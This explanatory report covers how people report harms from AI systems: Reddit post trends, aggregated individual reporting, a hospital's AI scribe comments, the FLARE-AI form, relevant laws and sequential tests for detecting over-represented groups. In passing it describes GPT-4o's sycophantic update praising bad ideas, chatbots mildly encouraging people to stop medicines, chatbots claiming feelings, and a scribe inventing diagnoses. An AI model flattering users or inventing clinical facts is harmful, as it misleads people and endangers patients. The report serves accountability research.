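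According to Dai and colleagues, however, a working paper from OpenAI's economics team found in September 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social-emotional issues. This doesn't contradict the Reddit study, which counts posts rather than messages.

A programmer may send ChatGPT 50 messages in an afternoon and never mention it on Reddit, while someone who talks to it once about a divorce may write a long post. If emotional messages made up 1.9% of all messages and were three times as likely as others to lead to a post, they would account for about 5.5% of posts. People also stop posting about things that no longer surprise them. Dai and colleagues think this is one reason posts about programming and studying declined, although some of those discussions may have moved to specialised forums.

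The 1.9% is also an average, so it doesn't show whether the share changed over time. The share could have doubled in a year and still be small. If the percentage still held and each weekly user sent just one message a week, there would be more than three million such messages a day.

Posts give a better idea of how strongly people feel. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, 1,332 posts in about a week complained about the new model, the loss of the old one or missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved therapy, companionship or a related emotional theme. Dai and colleagues see the gap between this percentage and the small share of messages on these themes as some evidence of how much these uses mattered to people. The percentage doesn't show that 30% of users were attached to GPT-4o, since attached users had the most reason to post. Some of the 406 posts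 may also have criticised OpenAI's limits on emotional conversations without describing an attachment.

### Why some faults spread and others don't

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that changes to its training had made more sycophantic. It was easy to mock because anyone could understand a screenshot of a chatbot praising a terrible idea, and anyone with an account could try to get a more striking one. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. By then, posts about emotional attachment had been rising for 11 months without causing a similar reaction. The earlier version that OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, but its flattery was milder, so screenshots of it were less interesting.

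The most widely shared examples are also a poor guide to normal behaviour. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot to praise an absurd business plan and 1% get a ridiculous answer. Those 100 people may all post it, while the other 9,900 have nothing unusual to post. The screenshots prove that the chatbot can behave this way, but not that it usually does. If all 100 people copied their prompt from one popular post, they all tested the same situation.

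Attention doesn't follow severity either. The first posts about how Twitter cropped women and how it cropped people with darker skin concerned the same software and came from users with similar numbers of followers, but only the racial case drew wide attention. Shen and colleagues suggest this was because people could easily copy and vary the tests, and because the Black Lives Matter movement had made them more alert to racial injustice. They leave the question open, partly because a later thread about gender got almost four times as much engagement as the earlier ones.

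Dai and colleagues' method only partly solves this problem. It counts a post with thousands of votes the same as one with ten when calculating a topic's share. But popular posts still have more influence on which topics the software learns, and the researchers exclude posts with fewer than two comments. A viral post can also inspire hundreds of imitations that each count separately.

Searching by topic can also find problems that nobody has complained about. Some people on r/ChatGPT are delighted that their chatbot says it is conscious or has feelings for them. A developer who collected only complaints or waited for a fault to go viral would miss these posts.

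When a fault goes viral, the developer can use the screenshots as a starting point and look for less dramatic versions in its logs. After April 2025, that would have meant searching for conversations in which GPT-4o had mildly encouraged someone to stop taking a medicine or put their savings into a weak business, in answers that few people would have found funny enough to share.

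## Reporting channels and what a useful report contains

A public post reaches the developer only if someone there sees it. A reporting channel gives people a fixed place to describe what went wrong, including what happened after the conversation ended. The tenant with the broken heating could use one if she found out days later that the chatbot had given her the wrong legal deadline.

### Aggregated individual reporting

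Dai and colleagues define aggregated individual reporting (AIR) by who takes part and what happens to the reports. The evaluated system is the one product that all the reports are about, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan algorithm. The affected population is everyone who may report on it, which can include people who never use it, such as the partner of a ChatGPT user or a patient whose doctor uses AI to take notes. The administrator is the organisation that runs the channel.

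An AIR mechanism then has three parts:

1. People in the affected population report specific experiences with the system.
2. The administrator combines the reports over time to work out how the system behaves.
3. Certain results lead the administrator to act, for instance by withdrawing an update or starting an investigation.

Many reporting systems take individual complaints but don't use them to address wider problems. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes people's complaints to their banks, which have to respond. This can get a customer's problem fixed. Academics have also found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from such patterns.

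The US system for reporting vaccine side effects comes much closer to AIR. Officials monitor it for side effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine. After the COVID-19 vaccines came out, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis (heart inflammation), and later analysis of the reports helped show that the higher risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues know of no public AIR mechanism for an AI system in mainstream use.

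### Who runs the channel

The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider.

| Administrator | Access to data | Power to fix the problem | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT | Has conversations and the dates of updates, and can collect more data | Can change or withdraw the product | Low, since it can narrow the scope, ignore the results or keep them private |
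| Customer, such as a hospital | Knows how its own staff use the product | Can restrict use, issue guidance and press the supplier for changes | Medium, since it doesn't own the product but did choose it |
| Outsider, such as a regulator or charity | Has little beyond the reports | Can't change the product, but can use publicity or legal pressure | High, if it has secure funding |

The developer is in the best position to fix a problem quickly, but users don't always have a way to tell the developer about it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) note that some developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was.

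Outside channels can be short-lived, because many depend on grants. For example, UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. Governments could provide steadier funding. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that a government could start with a small system and expand it.

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try both to learn from mistakes and to punish those responsible. People are less willing to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The US aviation regulator therefore handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and can guarantee that reporters stay anonymous.

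This is less of a problem for someone reporting a chatbot, since any fine would fall on the developer. But it could matter to professionals who use AI at work. A doctor who signed an AI-written note without spotting a wrong dose may not want to report the error.

### A hospital's reports on its AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a channel that a large US hospital system ran for doctors to comment on these notes in the scribe's app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe, made by Abridge, in 50,123 appointments. They left written comments on 467 of those appointments, or 0.93%.

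The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. They then removed 77 comments from groups that had little to do with safety, such as feature requests and praise, and regrouped the remaining 390.

| Group | Comments | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medication | 72 | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | Missing symptoms or phone numbers of sleep centres |
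| Wording and references to patients | 61 | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns |
| Medical history and treatment plan (two groups) | 60 | Missing diagnoses, issues that nobody had discussed |
| Records of discussions | 59 | Missing risks and benefits of surgery, missing examination findings |
| Who said what | 37 | Confusion between the patient and a caregiver |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | Information in the wrong section |

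These comments are good evidence that the scribe made errors that could harm patients, but they don't show how often. The medication comments concern about 0.14% of appointments, but a doctor who notices a wrong dose can correct it without telling anyone. Other errors may have gone unnoticed.

Only 55 of the 470 doctors wrote any comments, and one of them wrote 151, almost a third of the total. The sleep medicine comments seem to come mainly from one specialist, so their number doesn't show that the scribe was especially bad at sleep medicine.

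The grouping was imprecise too. On the first attempt, the software left 148 comments ungrouped, although they clearly included safety problems. After the researchers filtered the data, complaints about formatting still counted as safety-related.

The researchers compared the comments with a survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used scribes from other companies. Some of these doctors also described invented diagnoses and examination findings, as well as wrong vaccination records. Others found the notes accurate and thought the scribe prevented mistakes they would have made while typing and listening at once.

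The hospital had the first part of an AIR mechanism, since doctors reported specific experiences. It had only some of the second, since the researchers analysed the reports afterwards rather than as they arrived. No result automatically led to action. Dai and colleagues hope to build a system that detects safety problems in real time. Even without one, a hospital could act on these comments by telling doctors to check drug names and doses before signing a note.

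A single hospital can't easily tell whether others have the same problem. ECRI (2026), a patient safety nonprofit, runs a reporting channel for many hospitals and expanded it in August to cover AI errors explicitly. Its staff investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. In ECRI's survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality or safety, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had, which suggests a channel like this would miss many errors.

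### Incident databases, bug bounties and flaw disclosure

Incident databases cover many systems, unlike an AIR mechanism, which covers only one. The AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public. A recent entry concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The entry is useful evidence about misuse, but it doesn't describe a fault in the software.

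Researchers can count such events by type or severity, but they can't work out from them how often a particular chatbot gives bad advice, because the database doesn't include ordinary failures or the number of people who used each system. Wei and Heim also find that these databases lack industry support and often don't contain enough detail for developers to learn from.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find faults. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FLARE-AI* that many bounties for AI systems focus on security and exclude problems such as bias or misinformation. If 50 people report the same weakness to a bounty, the company needs only one good description to fix it, so the other 49 reports are extra work, whereas in an AIR mechanism they are evidence that the problem is widespread.

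Flaw disclosure is broader and doesn't require a reward. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to the developer or to a coordinator, who can warn other companies. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a centre to coordinate disclosures. Longpre says people currently either email a developer privately, and may never hear what happened, or shame the company on social media.

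An AIR mechanism could use the same forms and many of the same processes as flaw disclosure. Flaw disclosure can end once the developer fixes the reported fault, but an AIR administrator also compares the report with others to find patterns.

### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is a free, open-source website for reporting problems with any general-purpose AI system. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The systems included forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as security agencies and incident databases. The researchers found five common faults:

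- People struggle to find the right channel. Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms, so ordinary users are probably even less likely to.
- The rules on what to report are often unclear. Google defines four kinds of attack that use prompts, but its bounty form covers only three.
- The forms collect very different information. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while one from the nonprofit MITRE has 53. Most record the name of the model but not its version or where the person used it.
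- Developers rarely seem to share reports with competitors whose products may have the same flaw.
- Few systems tell people what to do with illegal material.

Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's form for reporting content, meant for ordinary users as well as developers, covered the fewest kinds of information.

A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes/no questions: whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves real or synthetic child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. Someone who says the problem couldn't be misused, for example, doesn't have to answer questions about attackers.

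The form has six required fields: a reporter identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so people can report anonymously. The longest version has up to 30 fields. Companies asked for more detail so they could investigate, while security researchers warned that a long form would discourage people from reporting.

FLARE-AI doesn't accept reports involving child sexual abuse material. It directs people to specialist authorities instead, because even possessing such images as evidence can be illegal and uploading them could spread them further. Some child safety experts had suggested that people send the evidence to the authorities and file a separate report, without the material, through FLARE-AI. FLARE-AI's stricter rule is safer for the person reporting, but the developer must then learn about the problem some other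 way.

At the end, FLARE-AI suggests a list of recipients based on what the person has written. If the report names a particular model, the list includes its developer and any relevant security agencies and incident databases. The person can change the list or download the report and send it themselves. The file uses a standard format that software can read, so recipients don't have to copy the information by hand.

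Most of this delivery system wasn't working when the site launched on 1 July 2026. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) called the site a demo that could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For other organisations, it produced a report and a list of recipients.

The CERT Coordination Center, a long-established group that helps companies deal with security flaws, receives reports from FLARE-AI. Its experts review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. This is promising for security flaws that affect several products, but it may do little for someone who got bad advice about a medicine or a lease.

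Neither announcement gives the number of reports received or problems fixed. Longpre and colleagues did not measure whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, which they left for future work. They tested early versions with security researchers, who reported flaws they had already found, but do not describe a similar test with ordinary users.

### Turning a complaint into a report

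Suppose the tenant relied on the 24-hour deadline, paid for the repair herself and couldn't get the money back. She might write to the developer, "Your chatbot lies about the law and it cost me money." Staff wouldn't know from this which answer to check. The table shows her complaint as a report with FLARE-AI's six required fields and four optional ones.

| Field | What she could write | How it helps |
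|---|---|---|
| Reporter identifier (required) | Her email address, if she is willing to give it | Staff can ask questions and tell her what they found |
| System (required) | The chatbot's phone app, free plan, model version unknown | Staff know which product to examine |
| Type of flaw (required) | False information that has already caused harm | The report goes to the right team |
| Description (required) | "I asked how long my landlord had to fix my heating. It said 24 hours by law and didn't ask where I live. The city's housing office says there is no such limit here." | Someone who knows the law can check the answer |
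| Impact (required) | Financial: "I waited 24 hours, then paid an engineer €180. My landlord won't refund me." | Staff can judge how serious the problem is |
| Time (required) | 12 January, about 7 p.m. | Staff can find out which version was running |
| Location (optional) | Her city and country | The correct answer depends on local law |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | Her exact question, and "I asked it again in five new chats. Three gave the same answer." | The answer was not a one-off |
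| Evidence (optional) | A link to the chat and a screenshot without her landlord's name | Staff can see what the chatbot wrote |
| Public disclosure (optional) | "I haven't posted about this." | Staff know whether others may already be discussing it |

The description separates what the chatbot wrote from what the housing office told her later. Without the office's account, the report would show only that she disagreed with the answer. She should also mention the two chats that didn't repeat the mistake, since they help staff understand how consistently the chatbot makes it.

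The tenant doesn't need to explain why the chatbot got the law wrong. Some academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted criticised a field for causes, because outsiders often can't tell whether a problem comes from the training data or the chatbot's instructions. They suggested adding a field for what the system should have done, where the tenant could write that the chatbot should have asked where she lived.

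A developer could investigate this report even if nobody else had complained, but its location field would be more useful if other tenants complained too. If they all lived in one country, the chatbot might have that country's law wrong. If they lived in many countries, it might be giving everyone the same deadline without asking where they live.

### What the law gives ordinary users

Laws on AI incidents mostly create duties for companies. Some also give the public somewhere to report problems, but usually only certain kinds.

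| Law | What an ordinary user can do | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Complain to a national authority about a suspected breach of the Act (Article 85) | Monitor high-risk systems after release (Article 72) and report serious incidents involving them (Article 73) |
| California's SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident to the state | Report such incidents to the state, if they develop frontier models |
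| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Report problems through a channel run by the provider | Set up that channel and report illegal content to the government |

Article 85 is the most useful of the EU provisions for ordinary users, because a person doesn't have to be harmed or work in the industry to complain. The authority must take complaints into account when it supervises the market, but the article doesn't entitle the person to compensation or a particular outcome. The complaint must also concern a possible breach of the Act, and a wrong answer about heating repairs isn't normally a breach in itself.

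Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but it covers only those who learned of the breach through their work, such as employees and contractors. It would help an engineer who revealed that a company was hiding safety problems, but not the tenant. Under the Act's original timetable, both articles applied from 2 August 2026.

The duties for high-risk systems start later. These systems are used for purposes such as hiring or credit decisions, or are built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The monitoring and incident-reporting duties in Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they should follow the same timetable.

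A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system. Article 55 separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. None of these duties gives users a right to see the reports.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to Wei and Heim, it also provides for a public hotline. These incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a frontier model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A user who noticed such an incident could report it directly to the state, but most harmful or misleading answers would not be nearly serious enough to qualify.

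If the tenant lived in the EU, she could ask for a copy of her conversation under data protection law and attach it to her report. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare complaints for regulators, so she would have to file any complaint under Article 85 separately. Neither that article nor SB 53 requires the developer to answer her.

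## How many reports make evidence of a pattern

Suppose 100 people report harm from a chatbot in March and 200 do so in April. The expected number of reports is the number of users, multiplied by the share who are harmed and the share of those who report it. If a million people used the chatbot in March, 1% were harmed and 1% of those reported it, there would be 100 reports. The increase to 200 in April could come from twice as many users, twice the rate of harm, or a news story that made people twice as willing to report it.

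Drug regulators also have difficulty interpreting a rise in reports. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005. These reports grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, so more prescriptions can't explain most of the rise. But the figures don't show whether drugs were doing more harm or people were reporting it more often.

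A known denominator turns a count of reports into a reporting rate, but that may differ from the true rate. By 11 June 2021, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, had 1,226 reports of myocarditis after about 296 million doses of mRNA COVID-19 vaccine, according to *Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?*. That is about four reports per million doses. The true rate could be higher, because people don't report every case, or lower, because some reports may be wrong.

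### Comparing shares instead of counts

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu et al., 2025) proposes a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the reference population. The test can show whether the group suffers more harm than average, even when the amount of unreported harm is unknown.

Imagine a chatbot with a million users, 18% of them under 25. It receives 1,000 reports, and 450 of those (45%) come from users under 25. Their over-representation, β, is 45 / 18 = 2.5.

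Young users may suffer more harm, or they may just report more. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the share of people who report divided by the share who come to harm. If 10,000 of the million users come to harm, ρ is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1. The ratio for one group, ρ_G, uses only that group's reports and harms. False reports count too, so ρ isn't quite the same as the reporting rate among people who came to harm.

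In the derivation, *R* means that a person reports, *Y* means that a person comes to harm, and *G* means that a person belongs to the group.

1. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals its reports per person divided by everyone's reports per person: P(*G* | *R*) / P(*G*) = P(*R* | *G*) / P(*R*). In the example, 0.25% of young users report, against 0.1% of all users, which again gives 2.5.
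2. From the definition of the ratio, P(*R* | *G*) = ρ_G × P(*Y* | *G*) and P(*R*) = ρ × P(*Y*).
3. Dividing one by the other shows that over-representation = (ρ_G / ρ) × relative risk.
4. If the over-representation is at least β, and ρ_G is at most *b* times ρ, the relative risk is at least β / *b*.

If users under 25 report at most 1.5 times as readily as the average user, their relative risk is at least 2.5 / 1.5, or about 1.67. Because the average includes the young users themselves, reporting 1.5 times as readily as the average user would mean reporting about 1.9 times as readily as users aged 25 and over.

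The reports can't reveal *b*, and the conclusion depends on it. All the rows below describe the same 450 reports.

| How readily under-25s report, compared with the average | Under-25s who came to harm | Share of under-25s | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as readily | 9,000 | 5% | 5 |
| Equally | 4,500 | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 1.5 times | 3,000 | 1.67% | 1.67 |
| 2.5 times | 1,800 | 1% | 1 |
| 3 times | 1,500 | 0.83% | 0.83 |

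If *b* is 2.5, the bound falls to 1, and the reports are no longer evidence that young users are harmed more often than everyone else. Young users may be harmed just as often and report it more.

Under-reporting that affects every group equally does not distort the comparison, because it lowers ρ_G and ρ by the same factor. But it is a serious problem if the harmed group under-reports more than others. If young users had twice the average risk but reported half as readily, they would file exactly 18% of the reports and the test would detect nothing. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), a study of New York's city complaint line, makes the related point that a high complaint rate from a neighbourhood that usually under-reports may signal a more pressing problem than the same rate elsewhere.

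### How unequal reporting can be

New York's complaint line also provides some of the best measurements of unequal reporting. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports about the same street tree to estimate how quickly residents report a problem. The first report shows that the problem exists, so the paper counts only the reports after it, until an inspector or work crew deals with the tree or a fixed period ends. It then divides that count by the time since the first report. If ten trees are tracked for a total of 100 days and receive 20 further reports, the rate is 0.2 a day, which means a new problem goes unreported for about five days on average.

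Residents of some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as residents of others. The first report of a dangerous tree in poor condition took an estimated 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. In New York, reports came faster from areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, though some of these relationships differed in Chicago. Residents also reported hazards about 3.3 times as readily as illegal damage to trees.

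A city that ranks neighbourhoods by number of complaints will therefore favour those whose residents complain readily. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which presents a design for software to sort New York's complaints, acknowledges that its own measure of fairness has this flaw unless someone corrects for reporting rates first.

Duplicate reports can't solve the problem for most chatbot failures, because a conversation with a chatbot usually has only one witness. The method used by Liu and colleagues requires several people to come across the same incident independently, such as a fallen tree. Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't easily handle private incidents such as food poisoning.

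Drug safety shows how low reporting can be. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* and *Why are there deadly drugs?* both cite a review of 37 studies in which the median under-reporting rate was 94%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% reached Canada's reporting programme, whereas 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian centre had their reactions reported. The figures come from different health systems and aren't a controlled comparison, but given the gap, it is still risky to assume that similar harms produce similar numbers of reports.

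Attitudes to a product can also change reporting. Asch, Luo and Chen (2024) analysed 620,456 VAERS reports in *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States*. For every 10% increase in a state's Republican vote, the odds that a vaccinated person's side effect appeared in VAERS rose by 5%, and the odds for a severe one rose by 25%. If the trend for severe effects held across a 30-point gap, the odds would almost double. The study compared states, so it can't directly show which individuals reported more, but the researchers saw no plausible reason for the vaccine to cause more side effects in Republican states.

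They found no such pattern for flu vaccines. An official who had estimated *b* from flu reports would have missed the political difference. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming users report on a controversial new companion chatbot the way they report on an office assistant.

These studies don't give a value of *b* for chatbots. A threefold gap between neighbourhoods could mean that one reports at 1.5 times the average and another at half of it, so assuming a *b* of 1.5 isn't absurd. But the studies don't rule out 2.5 for a group that is especially angry about a product or especially used to complaining online.

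### Checking after every report

A developer doesn't want to wait a year before comparing the shares, but an ordinary significance test is designed for one check at a planned time. Someone who repeats it after every report gets many chances to mistake a random run for a pattern, and will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm across all the checks combined.

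Dai and colleagues' betting-style test uses imaginary money in the same way as the alert for Reddit posts, but it bets on each report instead of each day. The bet is that a group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor β, so each report multiplies the money by

1 + λ(*x* − βμ₀)

where *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if it doesn't, and μ₀ is the group's share of the population. The test starts with the bet size λ at 0 and adjusts it using earlier reports.

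To test whether users under 25 are over-represented by more than a factor of 2, the developer sets βμ₀ to 2 × 0.18 = 0.36. With λ at 0.4, each report from a young user multiplies the money by 1.256, and each other report multiplies it by 0.856. If young users file 45% of reports, the money tends to grow. Raising an alarm when the money reaches 10 units again keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 10%.

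Testing more groups raises the threshold, as with the Reddit topics. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% chance of a false alarm among the groups, so with 30 groups the money must reach 300 units instead of 10. Because the money grows by multiplication, this requires only about 2.5 times as many reports.

The table gives rough numbers for the invented chatbot, where young users file 45% of reports. These numbers are for a test that uses the best bet size from the start, so a real test would usually take longer.

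| Over-representation to confirm | Reports needed, one group | Reports needed, 30 groups | Lowest relative risk if *b* is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 | 31 | 77 | 1 |
| More than 2 | 135 | 334 | 1.33 |
| More than 2.4 | 3,500 | 8,700 | 1.6 |

No single number of reports makes a pattern. Seventy-seven reports are enough to confirm that young users are over-represented by a factor of 1.5, but unequal reporting could explain all of that over-representation. The earlier bound of 1.67 was calculated from an over-representation of exactly 2.5, which no finite number of reports can establish.

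Confirming a pattern in a small group takes far more reports. If a group made up 1.8% of users and filed 4.5% of reports, its over-representation would also be 2.5, but confirming a factor of 2 among 30 groups would take about 5,300 reports instead of 334. A minority could therefore suffer as much extra harm as young users, but the test would take much longer to detect it.

Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it. Retesting the same reports at a higher β is statistically valid with this method. However, the guarantee covers only over-representation, so the test can correctly flag a group that is over-represented because of *b*.

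### The vaccine test

Dai and colleagues ran their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they had arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. Government figures gave the vaccinated population by age and by sex but not by both together, so they estimated each group's size by multiplying the two shares.

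They started with β = 2, assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. The counts below are for the betting-style test and include myocarditis reports from all groups.

| β | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | After 61 reports (23 March 2021) | After 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | After 69 reports (28 March) | After 259 reports (11 May) |
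| 3 | After 80 reports (5 April) | After 302 reports (15 May) |

Later studies found both groups to be at higher risk. The boys' result came later partly because the US did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. The first alarm for boys, on 8 May, must therefore have come mostly from reports about 16- and 17-year-olds.

The researchers chose myocarditis with hindsight, though they suggest that case studies in early 2021 could have led an official to look for it. But according to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*, the first reports of myocarditis after these vaccines came from Israel in April, after the test's supposed alarm on 23 March. An official who heard about those cases could still have run the test on the stored reports in April and learned which group was over-represented, which would have been useful but less impressive than discovering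 the problem in March.

An official could avoid relying on hindsight by testing every condition in the database. With 1,000 conditions and 29 groups, the money would have to reach 290,000 units instead of 290, which would take a little over twice as many reports. That might still have been fast enough for young men. Testing every condition would also produce alarms about any condition that is common in one group for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, because the test doesn't compare reports with how often each group normally gets the condition. Someone would have to investigate those alarms before blaming the vaccine.

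### The mortgage test

Dai and colleagues used mortgage data to check whether the groups their tests flagged had really suffered more harm. The news organisation The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants in similar financial positions. The researchers took applications to three of the largest lenders and counted an applicant as harmed if the lender refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

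Nobody had collected reports from these applicants, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, 90% of rejected applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those in the worst financial position did. In the second, every rejected applicant reported. The third and least favourable version reversed the first, with 90% of those in the worst position reporting and only 10% of those who counted as harmed.

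The table shows averages over 100 random orderings for the betting-style test. The relative risk is the true one for the first group flagged.

| Who reports most | Highest ρ_G / ρ in any group | Results at β = 1.2 | Results at β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 1.4 | 638 reports, relative risk 1.70 | 16,425 reports, relative risk 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 2.3 | 519 reports, relative risk 1.65 | 9,977 reports, relative risk 1.89 |
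| Applicants in the worst position | 2.7 | 403 reports, relative risk 1.65 | 4,629 reports, relative risk 1.76 |

The 16,425 leaves out one ordering that raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

When reports were poorer, alarms came sooner but identified groups that were less severely harmed. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 identified groups at higher risk but required 11 to 26 times as many reports. A regulator that insisted on the higher β would leave applicants exposed to harm for much longer.

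The test also did better than its guarantee. In the least favourable version, *b* would have to be 2.7 to cover every group, so β = 1.8 guarantees only that the relative risk is at least 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. But the groups the test flagged had an average relative risk of 1.76. The guarantee is calculated as if every group over-reported as much as the most extreme one, and most groups in the simulation over-reported by much less.

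That won't always happen. A quicker test, which has only an approximate error guarantee, raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports in the same version at β = 1.6. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they had suffered barely more harm than anyone else.

The simulation assumes generous reporting rates, since even the least willing applicants reported 10% of the time. At the lower rates found in drug safety, several hundred thousand people could be harmed before 16,425 reports came in and raised an alarm.

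### False and coordinated reports

People can file false reports in good faith, such as by blaming a vaccine for an unrelated headache or a chatbot for advice that was correct. VAERS doesn't validate reports when they come in, and *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?* suggests that the reports may partly measure public feeling about vaccines.

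Even a low rate of false reports can matter, because people who haven't come to harm usually far outnumber those who have. Dai and colleagues give a second formula for this:

share of the group harmed ≥ (β − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and *f* is the rate among unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate for all users, which is 0.1% in the chatbot example. If 15% of harmed young users report, *t* is 150. Without false reports, at least 1.67% of young users must have been harmed. If one unharmed young user in 1,000 also reports, *f* is 1 and the minimum falls to about 1%, the same as the average for all users.

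Coordinated reports are harder to deal with. Dai and colleagues, who proposed aggregated individual reporting, compare the danger to review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with hostile reviews. Suppose young users file 180 of 1,000 honest reports, which matches their share of the population. If an online group then added about 490 false reports from invented young users, β would rise from 1 to 2.5.

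A campaign of false reports can also hide harm. If young users honestly file 450 of 1,000 reports, 1,500 false reports attributed to older users would lower the young users' share from 45% to 18%. The sequential test doesn't protect against either campaign, because it counts false reports the same way as real ones.

One enthusiastic person can have a similar effect on a small system. VAERS accepts several reports from the same person, and one doctor wrote almost a third of the comments on the AI scribe. Dai and colleagues tried a simple adjustment for heavy reporters in the scribe data, but it didn't work. Counting each person once per problem would stop one user from creating a pattern alone, but an organised group with many accounts could still create one.

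Checking a random sample of reports is a better defence. If staff can match the sampled reports to real conversations, they can estimate how many reports in each group are false and correct each group's share. This works for a developer with access to the logs, provided the report form asks for a link to the conversation. An outside organisation must rely on what reporters choose to send, and strict demands for proof could discourage honest reporters.

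### What AI products lack

The vaccine test relied on official figures for who had received the vaccine. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages and is even less likely to know their race or health. An outside organisation would know none of these. The reports must also include the same information. If the reference population includes users' partners and families, nobody has a list of everyone affected.

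Counting users may not be the right comparison. People receive only a few doses of a vaccine, but one person may use a chatbot once a month and another for hours a day. Suppose users under 25 account for 45% of reports, 18% of users and 36% of conversations. They are over-represented by a factor of 2.5 when the developer counts users, but only 1.25 when it counts conversations. The per-user figure helps show whether a young person is at higher risk, while the per-conversation figure helps show whether the chatbot treats young people worse in each conversation. A developer who doesn't choose between these questions in advance can pick whichever answer looks better.

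Doctors also have criteria for diagnosing myocarditis, whereas users may disagree about what counts as manipulation or bad advice. If young users apply the word "manipulative" more broadly, they will report more manipulation without being harmed more. A developer could ask trained reviewers to apply one definition to all reports. But if it writes the definition after seeing which complaints are common among young users, it introduces the same hindsight problem as in the vaccine test.

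AI products also change while the reports come in. Suppose young users file 45% of the first 400 reports, the developer fixes the fault, and they file 18% of the next 400. Young users have then filed 31.5% of all 800 reports, which still looks like over-representation by a factor of 1.75. The developer would need to restart the test after each important update, and if updates are frequent, it might never collect enough reports to finish one. Outsiders can compare reports with public release dates, as Dai and colleagues did with Reddit posts, but they won't know about unannounced changes or which users were in an A/B test.

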